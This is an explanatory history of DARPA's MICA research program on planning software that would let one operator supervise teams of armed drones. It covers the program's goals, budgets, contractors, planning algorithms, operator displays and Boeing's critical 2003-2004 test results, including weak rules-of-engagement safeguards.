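# DARPA's MICA program: one operator for a team of unmanned combat aircraft

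## The 2001 plan: from several people per drone to one person for many

Mixed Initiative Control of Automa-teams (MICA) was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military. DARPA announced the program in April 2001. Each drone then took several people to run, and the agency wanted planning software that would let one person supervise many armed drones at once. Teams from companies and universities wrote the software, and Boeing built a simulated air campaign for developing and testing it. DARPA had planned on four years of work. Funding was curtailed in September 2003, about two years after Boeing's contract began, according to Boeing's final report, *Mixed Initiative Control of Automa-Teams, Open Experimentation Platform* (Corman, Herm and colleagues, 2004).

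### The staffing problem

Charles River Analytics' *Increasing the number of autonomous vehicles controlled by individual operators* describes the problem that led DARPA to sponsor MICA, in which the company took part. Each drone needed an operator to fly it, plus other people to run its payload and support the mission. Military planners wanted to use many more drones, but each added aircraft required more crew.

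The number of people each drone needed is uncertain. *Mixed-Initiative Control of Autonomous Unmanned Units Under Uncertainty*, the Carnegie Mellon team's final report (Thrun, Gordon and colleagues, 2006), gives two to four people per vehicle in the abstract and five or more in the introduction. It breaks neither figure down by job or type of aircraft, so the gap may only reflect who counts as crew. The starting figure still changes the size of the task. Moving from two people per vehicle to one person for five vehicles cuts the crew per vehicle by a factor of 10, and starting from five people per vehicle makes it a factor of 25.

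Miller (2002) argued that one person cannot pay enough attention to steer several vehicles continuously at the same time. Assigning several people to each vehicle might work, but it would make the vehicles less cost-effective and limit their roles. Miller concluded that one person would have to direct a team of vehicles, possibly while also flying an aircraft, and that this would require a change in how people controlled drones.

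DARPA mainly had in mind unmanned combat air vehicles (UCAVs), which are drones built to carry and release weapons. DARPA and the Air Force were already developing one in a separate program. According to DARPA (2002), two X-45A demonstrators went to a NASA flight research center in fiscal year 2001. The first set of flight tests was to be finished in 2002, and coordinated flights by more than one aircraft were to follow in 2003. The UCAVs were intended for strike missions and for suppressing enemy air defenses by attacking the radars and missile sites that protect an enemy's airspace. Congress had set a goal that one-third of the military's operational deep-strike aircraft should be unmanned by 2010. With several people per aircraft, a fleet of that size would have needed a large crew on the ground.

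MICA's link to the UCAV program was software, and it supplied no aircraft. DARPA's *Fact File* (2003), a compendium of the agency's projects, says DARPA expected to pass selected MICA technologies to the UCAV program during fiscal year 2003, but it doesn't establish that the transfer happened.

### What "mixed initiative" meant

Mixed initiative is a division of work in which either the person or the software may propose, decide or act, and control can pass between them. Jiang and Arkin (2015) reviewed how researchers have used the term, starting from the dictionary sense of initiative as the power to act or take charge before others do. They trace the term's use for teams of humans and robots to a 1997 paper by Kortenkamp and colleagues about tasks in which the two trade control, so the idea was still fairly new to robotics when DARPA used it in the program's name. The name also refers to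 automa-teams, which are groups of semi-autonomous vehicles working toward a shared objective.

DARPA said in 2002 that the software would plan the mission, carry it out and replan as events required. The operator could step in at any point, approve the software's allocation of vehicles and its proposed course of action, or tell it what to prefer. The Department of Defense's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet (R-2 Exhibit)* (2002), part of the annual request to Congress for research money, uses the phrase "adjustable autonomy" to mean that the degree of human authority could vary with what was "desired or required" during a task. Neither of these short descriptions reserves any particular decision for the operator, including the decision to release a weapon.

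### The solicitation

DARPA's call for proposals, *Mixed Initiative Control of Automa-Teams (MICA)* (2001), is dated April 13, 2001. Bidders had until May 30 to respond. The program was to run for 48 months, with a total budget of about $65 million over fiscal years 2001 to 2005. DARPA excluded research that would mainly make small improvements to existing practice.

DARPA asked for a hierarchy with a commander at the top, semi-autonomous groups of vehicles at the bottom, and software planning at each level in between. The agency reasoned that future military command would probably be organized the same way, and that the hierarchy would break the planning problem into pieces a computer could handle. Researchers had already built controllers (the software that forms teams, assigns tasks, plans routes and issues commands) with one or two levels. DARPA sketched three, but bidders could divide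 the problem differently.

The solicitation had three research areas. The first was the hierarchy. The second was the test platforms, beginning with a simulation and moving on to a small-scale hardware demonstration. Anyone who bid to build the platforms could not bid for the other areas, which kept the builder of the tests separate from the developers of the software being tested. The third area was for promising ideas that did not fit the hierarchy or dealt with only part of the problem.

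Within the first area DARPA named five research tasks, which Corman and colleagues summarize in a diagram of the program:

- Team composition and tasking: choosing which vehicles, weapons and sensors make up each team, and giving the team its job.
- Team dynamics and tactics: working out a team's strategy and the order of events in its mission.
- Cooperative path planning: routing vehicles together so that they avoid collisions and either avoid or engage threats.
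- Uncertainty management: keeping the plan workable when information is poor and an enemy is trying to upset it.
- Variable initiative interaction: letting operator and vehicles exchange information and hand decisions back and forth.

The first three tasks correspond to the three levels, which are team composition, tactics and routes. Each level passes assignments down to the next, and estimates of whether and when the vehicles can finish their tasks are passed back up. The other two tasks, which concern uncertainty and the operator, affect every level, so DARPA expected bidders in this area to address all five tasks, even if they concentrated on one. It strongly encouraged companies and universities to form teams.

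The test problems would grow as the software improved. DARPA wanted to begin with two to five teams of five to ten vehicles each (10 to 50 vehicles in total) and progress to five to ten teams of 20 to 30 (100 to 300 in total). The first milestone, a software simulation, was due in April 2004. Hardware work would overlap with it during the last two years and end in a demonstration in June 2005.

Within a year the schedule had tightened. In its February 2002 budget, the Department of Defense planned a "capstone simulation" for fiscal year 2003, with the full five to ten teams of 20 to 30 vehicles facing an intelligent adversary. That fiscal year ended in September 2003, seven months before the original milestone. The plans for fiscal year 2002 covered algorithms for forming teams, dividing up tasks and planning routes, along with two versions of the simulation. Software for a dialogue between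 operator and vehicles first appeared in the plans for 2003, although the operator's role is arguably the hard part of having one person control many aircraft.

### How many vehicles per person

The 2001 solicitation gives the number of vehicles and teams but not the number of people who would be in charge of them. It therefore contains no operator ratio, the usual measure of MICA's ambition, which is the number of vehicles that one person supervises. A ratio of 1:5 means one person supervises five vehicles.

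Corman and colleagues give the goal as 1:5 by 2003 and 1:30 by 2005. Thrun and colleagues are again inconsistent, giving one person for "five or more vehicles" in the abstract and one person for tens of vehicles in the introduction. The Department of Defense planned a demonstration in fiscal year 2003 with one operator and two to five teams of five to ten vehicles each, a ratio between 1:10 and 1:50. Even the low end is double Boeing's figure of 1:5 for the same year. In its 2002 summary, DARPA wrote more loosely of "one or a few warfighters" managing many teams.

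The 1:5 ratio may have been the minimum and the larger demonstration the hope, but the documents don't reconcile the figures. Any verdict on the program is affected by which figure is used. If one person had successfully directed ten vehicles in 2003, the program would have doubled the target in Boeing's report but only reached the bottom of the range in the budget.

The ratio of vehicles to operators is also a weak measure on its own, because one person can nominally supervise 30 vehicles by approving everything the software proposes. DARPA seems to have recognized this problem, since the solicitation required that operators receive enough information for "coherent and manageable control" and that the experiments support analysis of human performance. Corman and colleagues list further goals unrelated to the number of operators: a shorter delay between detecting a target and attacking it,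 closer coupling of sensing and strike, teams that could reorganize themselves, and replanning in response to events.

### Offices and money

MICA started in DARPA's Information Technology Office, which issued the solicitation with Maj. Sharon Heise as the point of contact. Later accounts usually assign the program to the agency's Information Exploitation Office.

MICA probably moved to the Information Exploitation Office (IXO) between April 2001 and April 2004, but the date is hard to narrow further. The office existed by March 2002, when Dean (2002), in *DARPA DAML Program*, reported that it had taken over a different project, on a markup language for software agents. Corman and colleagues, whose report covers work up to April 2004, wrote that their simulation was also meant to support the wider "IXO vision". The budget papers add little because they sort programs by funding line. DARPA's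 public summaries of MICA from 2002 and 2003 do not name a manager. Heise was the contact for the solicitation, but that does not establish who ran the program afterwards.

MICA's total cost is uncertain, though firm budget plans exist. In February 2002 the Department of Defense budgeted $11.779 million for MICA in fiscal year 2002, which was already under way, and requested $22.0 million for 2003. The two years add up to about $33.8 million, slightly over half of the $65 million announced. If DARPA had kept to both the budget and the original total, about $31 million would have been left for fiscal years 2001, 2004 and 2005. Actual spending may have differed from all of these figures.

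MICA's entry in the February 2002 budget may not include everything that DARPA spent on the program. The entry falls under program element 0602301E, as does Carnegie Mellon's contract, but Boeing's final report has the code for 0603760E, a line that also paid for other command-and-control projects. For fiscal year 2004, the administration moved MICA to a third line, 0602702E. In August 2003, DARPA still planned to use that fiscal year for an intensive evaluation of an entire MICA system, including some experiments with real hardware, but the funding stopped the following month.

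### The contractors

Boeing's contract period began in September 2001 and Carnegie Mellon's in November. The Air Force Research Laboratory in Rome, New York, monitored both contracts for DARPA. Charles River Analytics announced that DARPA had selected its team to develop strategies for commanding large numbers of drones. Whitlow, Funk and Miller (2002), of Honeywell Laboratories and Smart Information Flow Technologies (SIFT), described their project as a system for a human operator in charge of large UCAV teams.

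| Team | Part in MICA | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Built the Open Experimentation Platform (the shared simulation) and the Challenge Problem (the air campaign run in it) | Corman and colleagues |
| Draper Laboratory, Charles River Analytics, UC San Diego, Tempest Technologies | Developed a controller; Charles River worked on the link between the operator's display and the planning software | Charles River Analytics |
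| Iterativity, Ohio State University | Developed a controller with its own operator display | Corman and colleagues |
| Carnegie Mellon, BBN, University of Washington | Carnegie Mellon: planning under uncertainty. BBN: operator interaction and integration with Boeing's simulation. Washington: fast methods for estimating the state of the battlefield | Thrun and colleagues |
| Honeywell Laboratories, SIFT | Designed a system for one operator to direct a UCAV team | Whitlow and colleagues |

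Aptima, a human-factors company, and the University of California, Santa Barbara also worked under the program. The makeup of the teams fits DARPA's demand that bidders cover the whole hierarchy. Draper's team included Charles River to handle the operator's side, and Carnegie Mellon's included BBN. Only the Draper and Iterativity teams submitted controllers to Boeing for evaluation.

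## 2001-2003: how the planning software and operator displays worked

### One order, down the hierarchy and back up

In an invented example, a commander wants to disable an enemy radar by 10:00. The operator has two drones, one with a camera and one with a missile, and knows roughly where the radar is.

In DARPA's three-level hierarchy, the order goes first to the team composition level, which puts both drones in one team and assigns that team the radar. The tactics level sequences the team's actions: the camera drone finds and identifies the radar, the armed drone fires, and the camera drone photographs the radar to check the damage. The route level plans a path for each drone that avoids the other drone and known threats. Each drone's control software then turns the path into speeds and headings.

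Estimates travel the other way, from the route level to the tactics level to the team level. Suppose the armed drone's direct route passes a known missile site, and going around it adds 12 minutes. The route level reports the longer path. The tactics level moves the shot from 9:30 to 9:42 and recalculates the chance that each step will succeed. The team level receives the chance of finishing by 10:00 and the chance that both drones survive and are free for another job. If the odds are poor, the team level can add a drone or give the radar to a different team.

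In the diagram of the hierarchy that Corman and colleagues reproduce, battlefield information also enters at every level. Terrain, weather and the enemy's overall forces go to the top, detected threats and damage reports to the middle, and the current positions of targets and threats to the bottom. So in principle, a drone could swerve around a new threat without any change to the teams.

Splitting the problem leaves far fewer combinations to compare. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to form the teams, 1,000 ways to order the actions for each, and 1,000 sets of routes for each ordering. Planning everything at once means comparing a billion combinations, while settling the teams, then the order, then the routes means comparing 3,000. Dividing the drones into teams helps even more. Twenty tasks can go in about 2.4 quintillion different orders, but if four teams have five tasks each, each team has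 only 120 possible orders, or 480 in all.

The drawback is that the top level has to assign jobs before the lower levels have worked out the details, so it may give a team a job that has no safe route. The best plan may also need drones from two different teams. Reports from the lower levels let the software correct some of these mistakes, but each correction requires more planning while the drones are in the air.

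### Draper: a probability map and a timetable

Draper's controller followed the three-level scheme loosely. It had a level for choosing teams, but below that a single planner seems to have handled both tasks and routes.

The controller worked from a probability map that Draper called the Information Model. The map held estimates of the type, location and condition of targets across the region, including targets that sensors were tracking and undiscovered ones that intelligence suggested were somewhere in an area. These estimates determined the tasks to be done. An area with several expected but undiscovered targets could prompt a search, a tracked object of unknown type an identification flight, and a tracked target of known type a strike.

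The software chose among the jobs using tables that the operator filled in. For each type of target in each area, the operator entered a value for knowing about it, a value for destroying it and a value for confirming the damage. The controller then assigned drones to jobs to maximize the total value. In a simplified version of the radar example, if destroying the radar is worth 100 and the strike has a 70 percent chance of success, the strike adds 70 to the plan's total value. A search worth 20 would have to wait if the drones could not do both.

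The operator also had to express the commander's orders through these tables. To stop the software from planning attacks on a type of target outside a permitted zone, the operator had to set that type's destruction value to zero in every other area. To meet a deadline, the operator could start with a high value and lower it by hand as the objective came closer. The software did not help the operator find the right numbers. Setting a value to zero also only removed the incentive to attack and did not block the release of a weapon. Corman and colleagues saw no sign that either Draper's controller or its rival checked the rules of engagement before release.

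Draper's finished plan was a timetable, with a start time and a duration for every action by every drone.

### Ohio State and Iterativity: only the order matters

Ohio State and Iterativity's controller left most times out of its plans. It recorded only which actions had to come before others and which had to happen together, then repeatedly checked whether each action was complete. It also formed fewer, larger teams than Draper's controller. One of its logs lists a team of seven drones, while Draper's teams often had about three.

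A delay shows the difference. Suppose a headwind makes the armed drone in the example six minutes late.

| Step | Original plan | Timetable (Draper) | Order only (Ohio State-Iterativity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera drone identifies the radar | 9:30 | 9:30 | 9:30 |
| Armed drone fires | 9:42 | Not yet in position at 9:42 | 9:48 |
| Camera drone photographs the damage | 9:47 | 9:47, before any shot | 9:53 |

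The camera drone following the timetable photographs an intact radar unless the central planner has issued a new plan in time, whereas under the order-only plan it takes the picture six minutes later. Slow image analysis could cause similar trouble because Draper's controller waited a fixed time after each picture and then planned as if the results were in its map. A backlog of images could therefore leave it planning with old information.

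Corman and colleagues considered the timetable the more brittle design, and they are right about delays like these. But a timetable makes it easy to see whether the job will be finished by 10:00. A plan that specifies only the order of tasks could let the strike miss that deadline without breaking any of the plan's constraints.

The controllers also planned routes differently. Ohio State and Iterativity's software treated threats as hills in a landscape and sent each drone downhill toward its goal. A newly discovered threat became another hill, so the software could reroute one drone locally without changing the rest of the plan. If a drone got stuck in a hollow, the software lowered all the hills until the drone could move on. This kept the drone moving but did not guarantee the safest path. Draper's software searched for a complete route on a grid with 25-kilometer spacing and could not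 change one stretch of a route without recomputing part of the team's plan.

Neither controller could plan for the drones to communicate. One drone could not wait for another to report that it was ready, so the central planner had to arrange all cooperation in advance.

### Carnegie Mellon: planning for every observation

Draper, Ohio State and Iterativity wrote software that made a plan and replaced it when the situation changed enough. Carnegie Mellon wanted to compute in advance what the drones should do in response to anything their sensors might report. Thrun and colleagues based their work on the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard mathematical model for making decisions with incomplete information.

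A POMDP has a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions, a set of possible observations, and a reward for taking each action in each state. It also has two sets of probabilities. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ after action a, and O(o | s′, a) is the probability of then observing o. The planner never sees the true state. It keeps a belief b, which assigns a probability to every state, and updates the belief after each action and observation:

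b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ P(o | b, a)

The sum gives a prediction of how the world has changed, the term O adjusts that prediction for what the sensor reported, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the radar in the example is mobile and sits in either the east or the west valley, with a 60 percent chance of east. It has a 10 percent chance of switching valleys before the camera drone arrives, so the predicted chance that the drone will find it in the east is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 58 percent. The drone searches the east valley and reports nothing. If the camera reports nothing 20 percent of the time when a radar is present and 90 percent of the time when the valley is empty, multiplying each location's probability by the chance of that report gives 0.58 × 0.2 = 0.116 for east and 0.42 × 0.9 = 0.378 for west. Dividing each by their sum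 gives a new belief of about 23 percent for east and 77 percent for west.

Solving a POMDP produces a policy, a rule that gives an action for every possible belief. A good policy sends the drone to look again when another look is worth the time, because the calculation includes the value of better information. Thrun and colleagues planned a hierarchy of POMDPs, from the operator's commands through team composition and coordination down to individual paths.

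The main obstacle is the size of the problem. With 1,000 possible states, a belief is a list of 1,000 probabilities, and standard methods try to find the best action for every possible list. Most of these lists never occur in practice, because a vehicle is usually unsure about only a few nearby possibilities. Carnegie Mellon's software used belief compression. It collected a sample of beliefs, used a statistical method to describe each one with a few numbers, chose a limited set of points across the range of those numbers, and computed the best action for each point. In one demonstration, a robot searched a building for another robot. Its planner reduced the belief about the other robot's location to six numbers and looked up the next action in a table.

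The team used a market to allocate tasks among several vehicles. Each vehicle i has a plan fᵢ, which lists how often it will take each action in each state, and the plan's cost is cᵢ · fᵢ. The vehicles share physical resources, such as fuel, and resources that exist only in the calculation, such as the right to collect the reward for a task. If Dᵢfᵢ is the net amount of each resource that vehicle i uses, the plans are compatible when ΣDᵢfᵢ = 0, meaning that production equals consumption. The algorithm searches for resource prices p that make the plans meet this condition when each vehicle separately minimizes cᵢ · fᵢ + p · Dᵢfᵢ. With two armed drones and one radar, for example, the price of the right to strike the radar would rise until only the drone with the lower-cost route gained by buying it.

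The first POMDP planner was too slow to run repeatedly in a changing battle, and it dealt poorly with goals that had to be met in a certain order. During the first year the team began replacing it with a simpler planner for low-level decisions, and gave the drones automatic reactions to newly discovered threats to allow time for replanning. It is unclear how much of the belief compression or the market ever ran in Boeing's simulation.

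Thrun and colleagues distinguish four sources of uncertainty: chance events, missing information, the timing of joint actions, and an adversary who is trying to defeat the plan. They call the adversary the hardest of these and write that they did not address it in the first two years of a contract that ran for only about 25 months. However, the same report describes a game-theory method that computes the enemy's best reply to each plan and then chooses randomly among several good plans. The team applied this method to two small robots on each side, so their statement about not addressing the adversary probably refers to the main planning system, which was meant for use against Boeing's reacting enemy.

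A policy is also hard to show to an operator, because it specifies a response to every situation, whereas a plan is a single sequence of events. Thrun and colleagues found it "extremely difficult to convey in a single picture" everything that even a simple policy recommends. They briefly tried drawing the policy as a landscape in which the drone always moves uphill toward its goal, but untrained users found the drawing hard to understand, and it stopped working once the planner had to account for time. They concluded that a display had to combine information about the policy with the sequence of events that the planner expected. An operator who approves only the expected sequence has not seen or approved what the drones will do if events go differently.

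### What the operator could see and change

DARPA called the operator's display the variable initiative interface. Staff at Charles River Analytics, who built the one for Draper's controller, first spent time with drone operators to learn what information they used. The company wanted operators to set mission goals and leave the individual waypoints to the software. It planned to connect the display to the controller with several artificial intelligence techniques, including expert systems and Bayesian belief networks, partly to help operators understand the limits of the automation.

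The result had two displays. One listed the plan by aircraft or by target, and the other drew the planned routes on a map and could animate the plan. Iterativity's display showed each action as a tile in a sequence but did not draw the planned routes. It let the operator enter rough intelligence about an area and choose among four preset rules of engagement.

The operator could not edit a plan on either display, for example by moving one drone to a different target. On Draper's display, the operator could approve or reject a new plan but could not request one or change what triggered replanning. On Iterativity's, the operator could choose the triggers and request a new plan for one team, but could not approve new plans or request one for the whole force.

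Honeywell and SIFT tried to give the operator more control over the content of a plan. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) compares the operator to a quarterback, who calls a play by name and relies on the other players to know what it involves. The software stored each play as a tree of tasks. A ground attack, for instance, had to include flying in, attacking and flying out, and could include an attack on air defenses. The operator and the planning software worked with the same tree, so the operator could specify as much of it as time allowed.

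In the prototype, the operator might choose a play called "Airfield Denial". The software then required a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, most of which the operator could mark on a map. The operator could then press "Finish Plan" to let the software choose the aircraft, routes and remaining tasks, or go further down the tree and make some of those choices. The shortest way to create a plan took five selections. The software had to follow the operator's choices or explain why it could not, for example because the target was beyond the aircraft's fuel range.

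Miller and colleagues often chose to require a person to name the target, even where the software might have been able to select one. Calling a play still gives the software considerable authority, because the operator accepts in advance any version of the play it may produce. The team expected better awareness and a more balanced workload, but it did not yet have a simulation rich enough to test either with real operators.

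A companion paper, *Providing Appropriate Situation Awareness within a Mixed-Initiative Control System* (Whitlow, Dorneich and colleagues, 2002), covers what one person directing up to thirty UCAVs needs to know once they are flying. Because dozens of readings might change thousands of times during a mission, Whitlow and colleagues aimed for "adequate" rather than complete awareness. Operators would define their own alerts, such as a warning when a drone is low on fuel and has not reached its objective. They would also schedule decision points before the mission, and the software would list relevant factors that it had not considered. If events required a response faster than a person could decide, the automation would act first and inform the operator afterwards. This rule is the most consequential because they do not exclude the use of weapons from it. Whitlow and colleagues present all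 of these features as a vision and report no trials.

Aptima studied the operator's job more generally. Freeman and MacMillan (2002) argue in *Mixed-Initiative Control of Robotic Systems* that nobody can fully understand a complex planning system in the middle of a battle. They say operators need a rough idea of which situations the software can recognize, and detailed knowledge only of the ones it handles well. The paper divides the operator's work into seven classes of interaction and suggests features for the display.

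| Interaction | What the operator needs to know | Suggested feature |
|---|---|---|
| Configure the system | Where the software is competent and reliable | Reminders of important factors that the software ignores |
| Enter data | Which inputs correspond to real events | Categories in place of exact numbers |
| Review recommendations | When to question a surprising plan | Flags on uncertain predictions and untested assumptions |
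| Monitor the mission | Which departures from the plan are serious | Reminders of decisions that are due |
| Monitor the software | What normal performance looks like | Current performance beside the norm |
| Take direct control | When and how to take over | A clear sign of who is in control |
| Balance the workload | Which tasks can wait | None |

Workload is the only class without a suggestion, although it bears most directly on how many drones one person can supervise. Aptima then defined roles, information needs and displays for people who would use the MICA controllers. Linegang, Haimson and colleagues described that process in *Human control in mixed-initiative systems* in October 2003, after DARPA had curtailed the funding.

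### The simulated campaign

Boeing adapted the Open Experimentation Platform from a battle simulation it had been developing since 1994, and released the first version in December 2001. The platform concentrated on sensor errors, communication delays and the difference between what was true on the battlefield and what each side believed, and did not model flight in much detail. Runs included random variation, so measuring a controller fairly required several runs.

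The Challenge Problem was the air campaign run on the platform. Corman and colleagues put its length at three to five days in their summary, but at 24 to 72 hours in the plan for the experiments. The simulation ran at three to five times real speed, so a 72-hour campaign took 14 to 24 hours to run. The operator's side had drones for sensing, drones for attack and drones that could do both. In 2003, Air National Guard officers drew up a plan that used 38 of them.

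The enemy's air defenses shared radar reports, chose which missile site should respond to each drone, and moved sites after they revealed their positions. If the drones destroyed every command center, the sites kept fighting independently. The enemy also had mobile missile launchers and armored columns. Civilian vehicles and buildings created a risk of unintended damage. Operators received the rules of engagement and deliberately incomplete intelligence about the enemy as presentation slides. Boeing later added machine-readable versions and allowed the rules to change during the campaign.

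The platform already simulated the results of tracking objects with sensors, so it had less use for Carnegie Mellon's new tracking methods. After feedback from the government, the Carnegie Mellon team shifted its effort toward decision-making. Boeing wrote a small controller to debug the simulation, and this controller later became a benchmark for the research teams' software.

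## 2002-2004: demonstrations, cancellation and Boeing's tests

### Demonstrations instead of experiments

MICA originally planned experiments for the last quarter of 2002, in which Boeing would measure how well the research teams' controllers handled the simulated campaign. Instead, the program held capability demonstrations in October 2002. Boeing had issued seven small releases of its simulation since May to add features the researchers wanted for the demonstrations.

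The demonstrations were well received, but Corman and colleagues came to think they had harmed the program. A team can choose what to show in a demonstration, but an experiment against a reacting enemy exposes faults the team didn't know about. The researchers lost about a year of such feedback. The later tests partly support this view, since the controllers improved considerably once Boeing began reporting faults to the developers.

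Boeing kept extending the simulation through 2003. The scoring interface, which clients needed to collect the official measurements of a controller's performance, arrived only in mid-August. DARPA curtailed the funding in September, when Boeing had nearly finished planning the postponed experiments.

### DARPA's reasons

Corman and colleagues attribute the decision to "evolving priorities within DARPA" and give no details. DARPA does not seem to have published a fuller explanation. The command-and-control pages of DARPA's *Department of Defense Fiscal Year (FY) 2005 Budget Estimates* (2004) do not mention MICA. According to those pages, the command-and-control budget line lost $49 million in fiscal year 2004 because Congress had ended one project and reduced two other programs, none of them MICA. This is weak evidence about the decision, because the administration had already moved MICA's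 2004 money to a different line.

A general shortage of money probably didn't cause the cut, because DARPA's total funding rose from $2.65 billion in fiscal year 2003 to $2.83 billion in 2004, according to the same budget. Boeing's test results can't have caused it, because the tests began after the cut, though DARPA may have formed a poor opinion of the software earlier.

The decision to cancel MICA probably came late. DARPA's list of contracts for fiscal year 2003 includes MICA work by the Mitre Corporation, and in August 2003 the agency was still planning a year of intensive evaluation. DARPA soon returned to the subject, and by February 2005 the Department of Defense had budgeted $9.2 million for fiscal year 2005 for a different DARPA effort on controlling mixed teams of unmanned vehicles.

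### Four hypotheses

Boeing planned its experiments around four hypotheses. The first test was to determine whether the experiments should continue. If MICA did no better than existing methods, they would stop because further investment would not be worthwhile. After the funding ended, Boeing did not complete this step but still tested the controllers it could get.

| Hypothesis | Planned test | What happened |
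|---|---|---|
| H1: MICA's controllers, with an operator, do significantly better than current methods | Air Force specialists plan the campaign with existing tools and, if necessary, run it; Boeing compares their staffing and results with MICA's | The specialists drew up an outline plan but never ran it |
| H2: The controllers handle teams, tactics, routes and uncertainty in a realistic range of situations | Boeing varies seven factors, such as vehicle failures and the accuracy of intelligence, with three to five runs per data point | Boeing ran limited trials of two controllers, neither stable enough for statistics |
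| H3: The controllers allow safe and robust human control of 5 to 30 vehicles | An operator directs five drones in real time through a one-day scenario | Boeing assessed the displays but reported no measurements of operators |
| H4: The technology could enter service within two to four years | Real drones fly as part of the simulated battle, with simulated weapons | Little happened beyond planning |

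H3 comes closest to the program's purpose, but nobody properly tested it. Boeing had intended to count operators' false alarms and missed detections and to time their decisions. Even the full experiment would have covered only the low end of the range. Because five was the goal for 2003, the operator would have controlled one team of five drones while all the others ran automatically. A successful result would have given little evidence of whether one person could safely supervise 30.

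### How the controllers performed

Boeing ran the tests in St. Louis in the last quarter of 2003 and the first quarter of 2004. Draper submitted one controller, and Ohio State and Iterativity submitted two variants of theirs. According to Corman and colleagues, neither team's software showed "acceptable tactical utility".

The MICA controllers typically lost most or all of their drones while destroying two or three missile sites. Corman and colleagues put this at 12 to 18 drones lost for each enemy asset destroyed. The small controller that Boeing had written for itself lost about 1.67. The MICA controllers therefore lost roughly seven to eleven times as many drones for the same damage.

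The true gap may be smaller. The MICA figure seems to count whole missile sites, and a site in the simulation could consist of several separate radars and launchers. If Boeing counted these parts individually when scoring its own controller, the comparison overstates that controller's advantage. Corman and colleagues also don't give the number of runs behind either figure. Dividing 36 lost drones by three sites or by two gives exactly 12 and 18, which suggests a rough estimate from typical runs.

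Neither MICA controller ever destroyed either of the enemy's two air defense command centers, a result that doesn't depend on how Boeing counted. Boeing's controller often destroyed both, and then consistently had the advantage over the remaining missile sites, which no longer fought together.

Boeing's controller assigned tasks by auction. Each drone calculated the drawbacks of taking on a task and how much it could contribute, and the software combined these into a score and gave the task to the drone with the highest one. If two armed drones could attack the same radar, the one with the shorter and safer route would normally win. This is a greedy method, which makes the best assignment at each step without checking whether a different combination would work better overall. The research controllers used planning algorithms that needed much more computation and still did worse, so the choice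 of planning algorithm probably doesn't explain the difference.

### Why the drones were lost

At first, Draper's controller read reports from the simulation only at the end of each planning step, so it could go several hundred seconds without an update. A medium-range missile site's attack on a drone lasted about 25 seconds in the simulation, so twelve attacks could take place one after another during a 300-second wait. The long gaps also meant that the controller had to process thousands of reports at once.

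By the end of the tests both controllers were checking about every 10 seconds, but neither acted on threat warnings. Ohio State and Iterativity's software had never subscribed to them. Draper's had, but its probability map could not represent a missile site firing at a particular drone, so the planner could not respond by turning that drone away. The simulation offered 15 kinds of report, but Corman and colleagues could confirm that the controllers used only one in their planning, the tracks of detected objects. Boeing's own controller checked every five seconds and reacted to threat warnings.

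Draper's controller also replanned far too often. It made a new plan for the whole force every hour, and again whenever its map changed enough, which could be just a small shift in a target's estimated position. Drones moved to new teams or went home before they had finished anything. Some new plans took away the drones that were jamming enemy radar with radio noise, leaving the attacking drones exposed.

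Corman and colleagues write in their summary that both controllers replanned only globally, but in their detailed findings they report that Ohio State and Iterativity's local rerouting around new threats seemed to help.

A third weakness was that the drones did not cooperate once a plan was under way. Each drone carried out its part of the plan whether or not its teammates had arrived. Finding a radar by its transmissions, for example, took at least three drones, well spread out and sharing what they received. Draper added this ability during the tests, but its software formed the groups only after it had settled the routes, so the drones were often too close together, and occasionally one of the three was still on the ground. Ohio State and Iterativity's software did not use the technique. Boeing had introduced the three-drone requirement only that spring.

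Operators were supposed to work from deliberately incomplete information, but Boeing found that Draper's controller was reading the simulation's scenario file, which held the true numbers and types of enemy and civilian objects in each area. The controller could therefore plan routes around threats that its drones had not discovered. Draper had asked for a machine-readable version of the official intelligence, and Boeing wrote a preliminary one during the tests. But the software had failed even with the true data, so Boeing saw little value in testing it with worse information.

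Corman and colleagues leave open whether the research stopped too soon or the underlying technology was immature, but they are confident that more time would have brought "considerable success". Some faults were easy to fix, as the shorter reading interval shows. Others were part of the design. For its system to react to a missile launch, Draper would have had to change both what its map represented and when its planner ran, and the last few months of testing were too short to show whether those changes would have worked.

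### What the operator could control

Corman and colleagues wrote that the operator "could only initiate, accept, or reject a plan", though neither display allowed all three. A Draper operator who liked a new plan except for one drone's target had to accept the bad assignment or reject the whole plan. The operator could indicate the problem only by adjusting the table of target values and trying again.

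In one log from Draper's controller, the software updated its map six times in nine seconds and then requested approval to replan. The stated reason was that the situation had changed and the "objective value" had increased. The operator could study the new plan on the display, but the message did not identify what had changed on the battlefield. With frequent replanning, one person would have had to answer many such requests.

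Corman and colleagues, the engineers who assessed the displays, wanted operators to be able to assign a drone to a particular target, restrict the weapons used against it, and set the order of events. They did like how Iterativity's tiles made the sequence of a plan easy to follow and how Draper's animation let the operator preview it. Their judgments don't show how well an operator would have done under pressure.

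Applying the rules of engagement depended almost entirely on the operator, who had to turn them into target values for Draper's controller or choose among Iterativity's presets, with no way to write a new rule. If the commander changed the rules during the campaign, the operator had to notice the change and enter it, whichever controller was in use.

Corman and colleagues found no sign that either controller applied the rules in planning or before releasing a weapon, and Draper's controller caused damage to civilian objects even in the few runs Boeing managed. They don't report how many objects were damaged or how, so it is unclear whether the software chose a civilian target, a weapon hit something nearby, or the operator had entered the wrong values. Both controllers were too unstable for Boeing to measure how often they broke the rules. The tests therefore provided no evidence that the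 safeguards worked, which is a serious gap in software that directs armed aircraft.

Boeing's planned scoring system would have been a poor safeguard too. It treated violations as a cost that a controller could earn back:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Enemy surface-to-surface missile destroyed | +50 to +100 |
| Drone lost | -10 to -30 |
| Civilian object damaged or destroyed | -10 to -25 |
| Rule of engagement broken | -10 to -25 |

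A strike that destroyed one missile, hit one civilian object and broke one rule would not have lowered the controller's total score, because the penalties came to at most 50 points and the missile was worth at least 50. Tuning a controller to maximize that score would therefore have done little to prevent such strikes, although an evaluator could have spotted the violations because Boeing planned to report them separately as well.

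### The Air National Guard's plan

In September 2003, the month of the funding cut, MICA staff visited the 133rd, an Iowa Air National Guard unit at Fort Dodge with experience in planning air operations. The visit started the H1 comparison. The officers began with their objective, disabling the air defense command centers, and then worked out which drones each part of the job needed.

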